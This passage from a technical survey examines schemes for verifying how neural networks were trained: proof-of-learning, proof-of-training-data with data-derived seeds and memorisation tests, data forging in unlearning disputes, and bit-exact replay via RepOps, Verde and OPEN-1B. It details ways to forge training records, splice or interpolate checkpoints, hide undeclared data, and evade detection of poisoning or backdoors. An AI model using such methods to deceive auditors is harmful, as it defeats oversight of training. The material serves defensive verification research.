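Suppose now that the verifier replays every update with a perfect tolerance. A thief would then need a transcript in which every step is genuine and the last checkpoint equals the stolen model. The protocol establishes precedence, meaning that the holder of the transcript trained the model first, only if producing such a transcript costs at least as much as honest training. In Fang and colleagues' notation, for any method $F$ that receives the dataset $D$ and the final weights $W_T$,

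$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(F(D, W_T))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[C(P)\big]$$

where $C$ is cost and $P$ is a transcript from honest training. Jia and colleagues had argued that running training backwards is expensive. The inequality is more demanding, because it covers every method anyone might invent.

Experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that a thief can't reach stolen weights simply by training again. They repeated training with the same architecture, data and optimizer, varying only the random starting weights and the sampling of the data. Finished ResNet-20 models ended about 71 apart, although each model's weight vector had a length of only about 55. For ResNet-50 the figures were about 58 and 45. In both cases the angle between the weights of two finished models is roughly 80 degrees, so the weights have little in common even though the models do the same task. To reach one particular model,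 a thief has to use its weights as a guide.

Fang and colleagues next tested whether real training data could steer a new model towards the stolen one. They took one training step on each image in the dataset separately, at nine points between the random start and the end of training. No image moved either network closer to the target. Since the gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its images, this suggests that no ordering of the data would work. The result doesn't prove it, because averaging can cancel sideways movement. For example, if the target lies one unit due east of the start, the steps (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) both end further from it, but their average, (0.1, 0), ends closer.

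The researchers also optimized artificial images to pull the model towards the target, but this did no better. Reducing the training loss tended to increase the distance to the target, and vice versa. When they let the forger alter the optimizer, which the protocol forbids, the distance fell steadily but was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training takes.

A proof of the inequality would have to show that knowing the position of one low point in a deep network's loss gives no shortcut to it by ordinary training steps. No existing theory settles this, so a proof is out of reach. Some simpler models have a bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point, and everyone who trains to the end arrives there, but the loss of a deep network has many low points and many routes to them. Methods exist for transferring what one model has learned to another, but most preserve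 only the model's behaviour, while a forger must reproduce the exact weights.

Fang and colleagues do establish something about what a shortcut would look like. If honest runs cost $E$ on average, Chebyshev's inequality limits how many of them can be unusually cheap:

$$\Pr\big[C(P) \le cE\big] \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(C(P))}{(1-c)^2 E^2}, \qquad 0 \le c < 1$$

If the computation needed to produce an honest transcript has a standard deviation of 10% of the average, at most 4% of honest transcripts can take half the average or less. A method that reliably forged transcripts with half the average computation would keep producing transcripts of a kind that honest training rarely produces, and a verifier might learn to recognize them. Whether such a method exists is still an open question.

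An ownership dispute can partly avoid the question, because the true owner's timestamp shows that a later forgery came second, however cheap it was.

### A construction with its assumptions written down

So far, schemes have looked secure until someone tried a new attack. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* by first defining which forgers a scheme must withstand. They consider a dispute in which the owner and a thief both submit records for the same model, and the verifier has to choose between them.

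A record consists of a rule for the starting weights, a sequence of checkpoints $M_1, \dots, M_n$, and a training program $A_i$ and dataset $D_i$ for each interval, such that

$$M_{i+1} = M_i + A_i(M_i, D_i) + z_i$$

where the noise $z_i$ stays below a known bound. The forger wins if the verifier prefers the forged record and it cost less than honest training. Chang and colleagues allow the forger a great deal: the finished model, the owner's training data and every detail of the training algorithm, including the random seed. In return they assume two limits. Any program that reaches the stolen model more cheaply than honest training must have the stolen weights built into it, and finding data that produce a chosen update must cost more than computing the update. These limits take as given much of what Fang and colleagues could not prove.

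Within them, a forger can either build the stolen weights into the training program or make up checkpoints that no suitable data would produce. The verifier receives the program in executable form and may be unable to see what is inside it. Both tricks leave a trace, however, because the data have less influence on the checkpoints than in real training. For manipulated programs, Chang and colleagues state this as a theorem about mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

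$$I(D; M) > I(D^{F}; M^{F})$$

The left side refers to the honest data and checkpoints, and the right side to the forged ones. If a program moves toward the stolen weights regardless of the data it receives, its path is weak evidence of what that data was.

Nobody can measure mutual information accurately across hundreds of thousands of weights, so the scheme tests whether the checkpoints contain enough information to reconstruct useful training data:

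1. The verifier checks the structure of the record and the starting weights, much as in the original protocol.
2. The verifier creates a small set of artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them from one logged checkpoint leads close to a later one.
3. The verifier trains new models on the artificial examples alone and measures their accuracy on real test data. The record that gives the highest accuracy wins.

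The owner never has to hand over the training data, which is a real advantage over replay.

Chang and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three network designs, against seven forged records made by four methods. They divided the accuracy from the honest record by the accuracy from each forged one. The verifier chooses correctly when this ratio is above 1. With the largest artificial sets (500 or 1,000 images), the honest record always gave higher accuracy, but the ratio for the most successful forgery was only 1.07 to 1.41. With smaller sets, that ratio fell below 1 in six of ten settings, and the verifier would have identified the thief as the model's owner. The hardest forgery to detect was the one most like real training, in which the forger trains on real data with the stolen weights added to the loss.

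Each check involved adjusting the artificial images over 300 rounds and training three new models. Chang and colleagues give no running times, but they note that larger artificial sets, which the scheme needs for security, slow it down, and that language models might require a lot of computation. Margins were wider on the more complex dataset and often on the larger networks, which is encouraging, but the largest network was ResNet-34, which is far smaller than current language models.

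The scheme also needs several rival records, because it picks the best one and sets no threshold for accepting a record submitted alone. A regulator usually has only one record.

### Trainers who can afford to train honestly

Chang and colleagues set aside forgers with unlimited resources, who could try every possible record until one fitted, because they think such forgers would do better to train a model honestly. That reasoning fits a thief, who wants to avoid the work of training. But a state or large laboratory that has trained a model on forbidden data wants to hide what it trained, not to save work. Against such a trainer, the original requirement that forging take at least as many resources as training, $\mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$, can hold and still offer no protection.

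This trainer already holds the true transcript, so it may need to falsify only part of the record. It never needs to repeat the run, so it isn't hindered by the finding that independent runs end far apart. Timestamps don't help much either, because the trainer really was first.

Financial penalties work better against thieves and dishonest contractors than against states. *OVIG* requires the party doing the training to put down a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. For cheating to be unprofitable, the amount at stake, $L$, must satisfy

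$$L > \frac{(C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{dev}}) + (1 - p)\,V}{p - \eta} - R$$

Here $C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{dev}}$ is the money saved by cheating, $V$ is any further benefit from getting away with it, $p$ is the chance of detection, $\eta$ is the chance that an honest run fails, and $R$ is the payment for the job. For a simulated fine-tuning run of a million steps, a deposit of about $493 was enough when the verifier replayed 5% of the run, and about $2,436 when it replayed 1%. But with $p$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 0.5%, each additional dollar of $V$ raises the required deposit by about $21. $V$ is small for a contractor who skips some work, but a government that secretly acquires a military capability may value it at more than any deposit it would agree to pay.

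Choi and colleagues therefore set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The protocol must resist every computationally feasible attack, including those that use more compute than the original training. It must catch checkpoints that could not have come from the declared data. It must also prevent a trainer from finding, even after a long search, a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights. Proof-of-learning did not need this last property, because a thief who searched that long would have saved no compute. Choi and colleagues secure it mainly by fixing the random seed and the order of the data in advance.

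They describe their methods as heuristics without a proof of security, and say a capable trainer could still add small amounts of undeclared data, insert backdoors, or slightly edit the weights directly without being caught. Slight edits are hard to catch as long as the verifier has to allow for numerical noise, which is one reason to try to eliminate that tolerance.

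## Checking which data a model was trained on

A trainer who used forbidden data can hide it by declaring a false dataset that the verifier will believe. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require proof-of-training-data to meet two conditions, uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means the trainer cannot find a second dataset that produces the same weights through honest training. Faithfulness means the verifier can detect invented checkpoints. A training record that passes off the finished model as a random starting point violates uniqueness, because anyone could write one for any model.

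Formally, the verifier must accept an honest transcript with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and reject a false one with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both well below one half. This is meant to deter trainers who will lie only if they expect to get away with it. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the data, code and weights and will keep them secret.

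### A seed that depends on the data

To secure uniqueness, the protocol takes away two of the trainer's usual choices, the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed, which the trainer must compute from the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_a$ are the data points, $H$ is a public hash function, and $\circ$ joins strings end to end. The trainer picks a 32-bit number, $s_{\text{rand}}$, so that the same dataset can be used for several experiments. One public generator produces the starting weights $W_0$ from $s$, and another uses $s$ to order the data.

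If the trainer changes a single bit of $d_2$, the hash $H(d_2)$ becomes an unrelated string, so the outer hash has a different input and $s$ changes completely. The generators then give new starting weights and reshuffle the whole dataset. Removing a document has the same effect.

Making the seed depend on the training data defeats an attack in which the trainer designs artificial data to push the model towards chosen weights. To design such a batch, the trainer has to know the model's weights when the batch comes up. Those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the batch, so every change to the batch also changes the weights that the trainer designed it for. Data that pushed a model in the same direction whatever its weights would get around this, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make it.

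A trainer could also try many random seeds to find one from which honest training produces the target weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible for ordinary neural networks. The units in a hidden layer can be reordered without changing what the network does, so a layer of $b$ units has $b!$ equivalent arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which isn't always true, and it fails for linear models, where every start leads to nearly the same result. Choi and colleagues don't establish the exact conditions under which it holds.

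The seed also determines the validation set, the data held back from training for comparison. This set consists of the last points in the shuffled order. If trainers could choose it themselves, they could bias every test that compares it with the training data. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) notes that dataset inference, a related method that compares suspect data with held-out data, also requires the held-out data to be a random split.

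The method requires the trainer to have the dataset before training begins. If the data arrive in large instalments, each instalment can have a new seed, but the method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data are not known in advance.

### What a checkpoint remembers

The verifier can recompute the seed and compare the starting weights directly. Confirming that the trainer then used the declared data in the declared order would normally require replaying the run. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign. Just after training on a text, a language model predicts it slightly better than it predicts similar text that it has never seen. They measure this with a memorisation score for a data point $d$ at a checkpoint $W$:

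$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W)$$

$L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is the validation set, so the score is the amount by which the loss on $d$ is lower than the average loss on unseen data. The jump in the score from one checkpoint to the next is

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.30 to 3.25 between two checkpoints, while the loss on one document falls from 3.28 to 3.15. The document's score, which is the validation loss minus the document's loss, rises by 0.08, from 0.02 to 0.10. The subtraction removes the effect of the model's general improvement, which isn't evidence about this document.

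The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The run took 18,000 steps and about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), slightly less than one pass through the data. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. On average, the score for each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then declined. The pattern disappeared when the researchers assigned data to segments in a different random order. A run with two passes over the same data also showed the pattern.

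Choi and colleagues also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. At the last checkpoints, the jumps were hard to distinguish from those for unseen data in the smallest of the three models, but remained distinct in the largest.

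Later work on other questions supports the basic effect. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, better methods confirmed that models remember later data more, although early experiments with Pythia had suggested that the order of the data made no difference. *Hubble* (2025) found a similar rise and decay in memorisation, though for passages repeated 256 times in the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) based a test of a model's origin on the correlation between what it remembers and the order of its training data. The evidence was much stronger for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters than for those with 1.4 billion or fewer, which is encouraging because Choi and colleagues' own experiments stopped at one billion.

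The verifier can use the jumps to test the declared order of the training data. At each checkpoint, the verifier estimates the median jump for training data in general, then samples points from the segment declared to come just before that checkpoint. If the declared order is wrong, each sampled point's jump has an even chance of exceeding the median. With 100 points, 70 or more would exceed it by chance only about once in 25,000 tries. The test shows which segment a point belonged to, but not the exact step at which the model trained on it.

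### Estimating how much data the trainer left out

A trainer may claim to have used more data than they did, perhaps to exaggerate how much safety training they did. Let $\kappa$ be the share of a segment's declared data that the trainer skipped. Skipped points should look just like validation points, since the model has seen neither.

To estimate $\kappa$, the verifier finds the jump that marks the bottom tenth of validation points. (The threshold can vary, but should be well below one half.) Let $F$ be the share of a group of points that falls below this mark. For validation points, $F_{\text{val}}$ is 10% by construction. For points that the model really trained on, $F_{\text{trained}}$ should be much smaller, because most of them jump. The declared segment is a mixture of trained and skipped points:

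$$F_{\text{declared}} = (1-\kappa)\,F_{\text{trained}} + \kappa\, F_{\text{val}} \;\ge\; \kappa\, F_{\text{val}}$$

Dividing by $F_{\text{val}}$ gives an upper bound on the share left out:

$$\lambda = \frac{F_{\text{declared}}}{F_{\text{val}}} \ge \kappa$$

For example, suppose 0.5% of trained points fall below the mark. An honest segment then has $\lambda = 0.5/10 = 0.05$, so the trainer could have skipped at most about 5% of it. If the trainer skipped half, the share below the mark is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.25%, and $\lambda$ is 0.525, just above the true value of 0.5.

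The bound is useful only if the model has memorized its training data well. If 4% of trained points fell below the threshold, an honest segment would have $\lambda = 0.4$, and the verifier could not rule out that 40% of the data was missing. For roughly this reason, the bound was too loose to help with the smallest Pythia model, though it was tight for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models.

Choi and colleagues simulated GPT-2 runs in which the trainer skipped none, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. Using 1% of the data, they could consistently tell complete segments from incomplete ones across 20 random seeds, even when only 5% was missing. For the largest Pythia model, $\lambda$ was only about 0.05 when the trainer was honest and checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so trainers may not need to save checkpoints often. Because $\lambda$ is only an upper bound, a high value doesn't prove that data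 is missing, and the verifier has to replay the segment to find out.

### Joined runs and interpolated checkpoints

The same memory effect exposes checkpoints that did not come from the declared training. Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, as a trainer might do to hide the data the second run had used up to that point. The weights changed abruptly at the join, as they did in Jia and colleagues' spliced transcripts. The memorisation scores also revealed the join. A checkpoint from an unspliced run still shows slight memorisation of several earlier segments, but the first checkpoint after the join showed none for the segments before it.

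A forger can avoid the jump by filling the gap with weighted averages of the two end points, $aW_j + (1-a)W_i$, for a series of values of $a$. The researchers trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and interpolated from there to a final model. They chose values of $a$ that kept the validation loss looking normal. But the averaged checkpoints showed no extra memorization of the data supposedly used just before them, and a 1% sample was enough to reveal this. Interpolating between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the largest Pythia model gave the same result. A forger could create the missing memorization by briefly training each average on the declared data, though this would move the weights further and might be noticeable.

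These tests take about 1.3% of the original training compute. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on 1% of the declared data at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of validation data and of other training data at one checkpoint each. That makes four loss computations on 1% samples, each taking about a third of the work of training on the same data, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3. Replaying suspicious segments takes additional compute.

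### Undeclared data

The memorisation tests cannot detect data that the trainer added without declaring it. The verifier can only score documents it has, and a trainer hiding forbidden data will not hand that data over. A model can therefore have learned from undeclared data even when all the declared data is genuine, in the right order and well memorised.

Choi and colleagues tampered with the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run by adding either 50% more data from OpenWebText or 5% more from a different source, code from GitHub. The memorisation test showed no difference from an honest run, but replaying the segment revealed the added data. The repeated training ended further from the logged checkpoint than numerical noise could explain. On the smallest Pythia model, replay also detected added data equal to 1/32 of the segment.

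The verifier still has to choose the right segment to replay. With 18 segments of equal length, replaying one at random takes about 5.6% of the training compute and has a 5.6% chance of finding a single tampered segment. Data added throughout the run is easier to find, since replaying almost any segment would reveal it. Data concentrated in one segment may make the weights move further there than in neighbouring segments, and the GPT-2 tests showed this effect even when only 5% of added code was used. The full protocol therefore replays every segment whose weight change stands out and a few chosen at random. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added in a few segments would escape both checks.

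A trainer can also skip some declared data and train on undeclared data in its place. The segment then has the usual number of updates, so its weight change looks normal. If the trainer skips a lot of data, $\lambda$ will rise. But in the example above, $\lambda = 0.05$ on an honest segment was consistent with about 5% of the data being missing. In the GPT-2 run, 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens.

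This asymmetry makes the method better suited to rules that require certain data than to rules that forbid it. A verifier can use quick tests to check that a company included required data, such as examples of safe behaviour. To check that a company left out forbidden data, the verifier needs to know that it used no data beyond what it reported, and the quick tests can't show that. Most of the rules that regulators and treaty partners would care about forbid data rather than require it.

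Adding even a small amount of data to a training set can do serious harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to compromise a language model stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. Donaghy and colleagues cite this result against both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data. They argue that methods with only probabilistic guarantees could miss a backdoor, and that trainers should make every step exactly reproducible.

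Liu and Sharma compared Choi and colleagues' statistical test with their own system, which replays a random 1% of updates during training. They replaced, added or removed sequences of training data at various rates. Their system detected all three kinds of tampering with near certainty at the rates that earlier research had found sufficient for effective poisoning, although they spread the tampering evenly over the run, which favours random checks. The statistical test could not reliably detect additions, which confirms a limitation that Choi and colleagues had reported in 2023. Choi and colleagues relied on replay to detect additions, so the comparison is a little unfair to them and does not show how Liu and Sharma's system compares with their full protocol.

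### Can one record fit two datasets?

Even replay identifies the training data only if no other data would have produced the same updates, and privacy research has challenged this assumption. When people ask a company to delete their data from a model, the proper remedy is to retrain without it, which is expensive. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that a company might instead falsify the training record, a practice the paper called forging. The company would keep the genuine checkpoints and replace each batch containing the unwanted data with a different batch that gives nearly the same update.

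Forging is possible because an update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have similar averages. To find a substitute, the forger draws many candidate batches at random from the remaining data, computes the gradient of each and keeps the closest match. Larger batches make this easier because their averages vary less.

Membership inference tests predict from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used forged training records to contest these predictions. If an artist presented such a prediction in court, the company could reply with a forged record that leads to almost the same model without the artist's work. Kong and colleagues argue that this creates reasonable doubt, since the company only has to show that it could have trained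 the model without the disputed example.

Kong and colleagues tested the idea on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The forger tried 200 candidates for each substitution. They report valid forged records for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. Against the two most reliable membership tests, the figures rose to 99.9% and 95.7%. The method doesn't work for outliers, because no combination of ordinary examples has the same gradient as an example unlike the rest. One novel among thousands would therefore be easier to hide than a document on a subject that appears nowhere else in the data.

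Kong and colleagues counted a record as valid if the forged model was close to the original and the membership tests gave the same results on both. They did not compare the errors in individual steps with the hardware noise in an honest training run, so their percentages do not show that the records would pass a careful replay.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four small models on images, text and tabular data, repeated every training step ten times to find the largest honest error, and then forged batches with the published methods. The results depended on the number format. Float32 stores each number in 32 bits. Float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits, which is faster but less precise, and bfloat16 is the less precise of the two.

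| Number format | Largest honest replay error | Forging error, whole batch replaced | Forging error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | Up to 10⁻⁶ | At least 10,000 times larger | About 10 to 100,000 times larger |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 10,000 times larger | Varies widely over training |
| bfloat16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times larger | Same size to 10 times larger |

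Suliman and colleagues' result applies, rather than Kong and colleagues', when a verifier replays the forged steps with a tolerance based on measured noise. Existing forgeries would then usually fail. Kong and colleagues' conclusion still holds in disputes where nobody replays the record or the verifier sets a loose tolerance.

The bottom right cell is the exception, and it matters for large language models. A single example is easiest to replace when the model already predicts it well, because its gradient is then small, as are the gradients of many possible substitutes. Models rarely predict an example that well early in training. The image classifiers were trained on each example once per epoch, so the forger needed a good substitute in every epoch. In a run with a single pass through the data, one substitute is enough. Developers commonly train large language models in a single pass,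 with bfloat16 and very large batches, and all three conditions help the forger. Suliman and colleagues' largest model had under six million parameters, so how well forging would work on large language models is unknown.

A forger might do better by constructing new examples than by searching through existing ones. Suliman and colleagues prove that, for simple fully connected networks, no two different single examples have exactly the same gradient. They also show that larger batches can have infinitely many exact substitutes. They constructed substitutes with an error of only about 10⁻⁷, but these images may not have valid pixel values. They suspect that finding substitutes with valid values is computationally infeasible. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which a training step provably has no exact forgery. A verifier can check these conditions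 efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) extends the theory to approximate forgeries by analysing what fraction of all possible data points would match a given gradient to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Under certain assumptions, this fraction shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. With $d = 10$ and $r = 2$, making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes forgeries 100 million times rarer. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use strange data, which a verifier could recognise with statistical tests. That seems plausible for exact or nearly exact matches. But a forger searches deliberately, so the rarity of forgeries among random points doesn't show that they are hard to find.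 With a loose tolerance, the forger may not need strange data.

Choi and colleagues' seed offers a different defence that does not depend on the size of the error. If the trainer removes a document from the declared dataset after training, the seed changes, and the genuine checkpoints no longer match the starting weights and data order that the new seed dictates. The seed also prevents a forger from picking convenient batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a company has deleted data from a model, is designed to resist two attacks, one of which also relies on the forger's control over random sampling. Choi and colleagues' defence works only if the trainer adopted the seed before training, so it cannot help in a dispute over a model that already exists.

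Computing the seed from the dataset also doesn't stop a trainer who plans ahead. The trainer could compute the seed from a clean dataset, then replace one declared document with a forbidden one during training. The starting weights and the data order would both be correct. On replay, the error would be only the difference between the two documents' gradients, divided by the number of documents in the batch and scaled by the learning rate. In a large batch, with bfloat16, that could be within the tolerance.

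A verifier that accepted no error would almost certainly detect even this substitution. Suliman and colleagues did achieve exact replay on the same graphics chip by turning off auto-tuning, in which the software picks the fastest routine for each calculation. On a different model of chip, however, the error was about 10⁻⁶, ten times larger than with auto-tuning left on.

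## Replaying training bit for bit

Verifiers need a tolerance only because honest runs don't match exactly. If they matched, a verifier could compare hashes, and a single differing bit would show that something in the record was false. To get an exact match, engineers have to find every point where chips compute differently and either remove the difference or record what the trainer's chip did.

### Why honest runs differ

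Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, and every addition rounds its result, so a sum can depend on how the additions are grouped. In float32, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart, which gives

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1 = 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad 16{,}777{,}216 + (1 + 1) = 16{,}777{,}218$$

In the first sum, adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which float32 cannot store, so the computer rounds it back down to 16,777,216. The second 1 is lost the same way. In the second sum, the computer adds the two ones first and then adds 2 to the large number, giving 16,777,218, which float32 can store.

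A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and combines the partial results. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the order of the additions depends on the chip's number of computing units, which changes how the work is divided, and on its memory speed.

Chips differ in other ways too, several of which Donaghy and colleagues had to deal with in OPEN-1B:

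- **Fused operations.** Hardware can compute $a \times b + c$ in one operation that rounds once, or multiply, round, add and round again. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 when fused. Otherwise it is 0, because 1.0201 becomes 1.02 before the subtraction.
- **Very small numbers.** Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
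- **Division.** To divide by 6, an ordinary processor divides and rounds, but Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. The last digit can differ.
- **Random numbers.** An ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different series from the same seed. Two runs that start from different random weights have nothing in common from the first step.

Software is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger because every bit of the result must also match on different kinds of hardware. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but three types of Nvidia GPU produced three different models from the same seed, software version and deterministic settings. Determinism may be enough for a verifier who has the same chips as the trainer, but a verifier who cannot buy those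 chips or does not trust them needs reproducibility.

### Recording how the trainer's chip rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add numbers in its own order and then correct for the resulting differences. The trainer computes each layer of the network in 64-bit precision (float64) and rounds the output to 32-bit (float32). The order of the additions changes only the last few digits of the float64 result, so two chips nearly always round to the same float32 number.

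The exceptions are enough to make the runs diverge. Srivastava and colleagues give an example one level down, with sums in float32 rounded to float16:

| Order of addition | Sum in float32 | Rounded to float16 |
|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.162813186645508) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.162813186645508 | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The two sums differ by about two millionths. But 23.3828125 is halfway between two neighbouring float16 numbers, so one sum rounds up and the other down.

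The trainer therefore logs the rounding direction for each value near the midpoint between two float32 numbers, and an auditor with a different chip rounds the same way. The trainer marks all other values "ignore", because copying the direction can cause an error when a value is almost exactly a float32 number. One chip may compute a value just above that number and round down, while another computes a value just below it and rounds up. Both reach the same number, but if the auditor's value were the lower one, copying "down" would produce the next lower float32 number.

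This worked for every pairing of the three types of GPU, both in training an image classifier with 23 million weights and in fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing, which requires repeating the whole run, took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The size of the log is the main limitation. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte, and the GPT-2 log came to about 20 megabytes per step. That is less than 1% of the space needed to save the model's weights at every step, which a strict version of proof-of-learning would require. But each of those steps processed only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, a typical OPEN-1B step, with 4.7 million tokens, would produce a log of more than 160 gigabytes.

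Almost all of the log is unnecessary. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, and none when the researchers rounded five bits more coarsely. But nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting, so the trainer has to log them all.

A dishonest trainer also has some freedom in what to log, because the auditor will accept either rounding direction for a value near a midpoint. With $n$ such values, the trainer can choose among $2^n$ models. Srivastava and colleagues consider it unlikely that a trainer could use this to plant a chosen backdoor, since all of these models come from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work. That analysis would be useful, because even 20 such values per step give the trainer 200,000 rounding choices over 10,000 steps.

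### Fixing the order of every operation

The alternative is to make every chip do the same arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library for doing this. RepOps comes from Gensyn, a company that aims to spread AI training across a network of untrusted machines. An earlier Microsoft library, RepDL, took the same approach.

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a sum of products:

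$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

No entry depends on any other, so a chip can compute the entries in any order or all at once. Rounding depends only on the order of the additions within an entry, and RepOps always adds from $k = 1$ to $k = K$. Large matrices have millions of entries, so a chip can still do much of the work in parallel. Arun and colleagues measured an overhead for large matrices of about 35% on one Nvidia GPU and 60–70% on another. For small matrices of 256 × 256 entries, it was around 200%. Training a language model with about a billion weights took 67% longer than usual on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4.

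RepOps handles the other differences between chips by using one convention on all of them, usually that of the least capable chip. It avoids fused operations, and it replaces very small numbers with zero on all hardware because Apple's GPUs do so. To make random numbers match, it computes the number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so the number is the same whichever part of whichever chip computes it.

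The 2025 version worked only in float32 and on one GPU at a time. Large models train on many GPUs, which combine their gradients at every step, and the order in which the gradients are added also affects the result.

### Settling a dispute by finding the first different step

If honest parties always get the same bits, any disagreement means that someone is wrong, and a referee with little computing power can find out who. Arun and colleagues use this fact in Verde, a protocol for customers who pay companies to train models. The customer gives the same job to two or more companies. If their results differ, the protocol finds the first operation on which they disagree, and the referee repeats only that operation to see who is wrong. This is called refereed delegation, and Canetti and colleagues proposed it for ordinary computer programs in 2013.

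Suppose that two companies each run 1,000,000 training steps, save 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and report different final weights. The search might go as follows:

1. Each company sends the referee the hashes of its 100 checkpoints. They agree up to step 370,000 and differ at step 380,000.
2. Both companies repeat the 10,000 steps in between and hash every hundredth one. The hashes agree up to step 374,100 and differ at step 374,200.
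3. Both repeat those 100 steps and hash each one. They agree at step 374,157 and differ at step 374,158.
4. Both repeat step 374,158 and send a hash for every operation in it, such as each matrix multiplication. The first difference is at operation 2,310.
5. Both reveal their records of operation 2,310, which list the operation, the hashes of its inputs and the hash of its output. The inputs match but the outputs don't. The referee obtains the inputs, carries out the operation and sees which company was right.

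Each company repeats 10,101 steps, about 1% of the run. The referee compares hashes and performs a single operation, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints instead of 100, the companies would repeat just over 5% of the run, but the storage needed for a model with eight billion weights would fall from a few terabytes to a few hundred gigabytes.

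If the two records name different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the customer's specification. If the inputs differ, the referee asks each company to prove that its input came from the state both had agreed on, which only the honest company can do. Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from the records of the step before it, so a company cannot change its account of that step once the referee has the hash.

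Verde guarantees the right result if at least one company is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. The customer also pays for the training at least twice.

Regulators will rarely find a second company that has trained the same secret model, but the search could still help them when an auditor repeats a stretch of training and reports a mismatch that the trainer denies. Srivastava and colleagues designed their scheme, which uses a similar search, to hold both sides accountable. The auditor must identify the step at which the trainer went wrong, and a judge can check the accusation even if they can repeat only a small part of the run. This would matter in a treaty, where one state might falsely accuse another.

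### OPEN-1B: a complete run that others can replay

In September 2026, Gensyn published OPEN-1B, which applies RepOps to a whole pretraining run. Donaghy and colleagues trained its 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips in six machines. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 1% of the compute used for GPT-3. The run took 29.5 days and 80,957 steps. At every step, the software computed a hash of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state.

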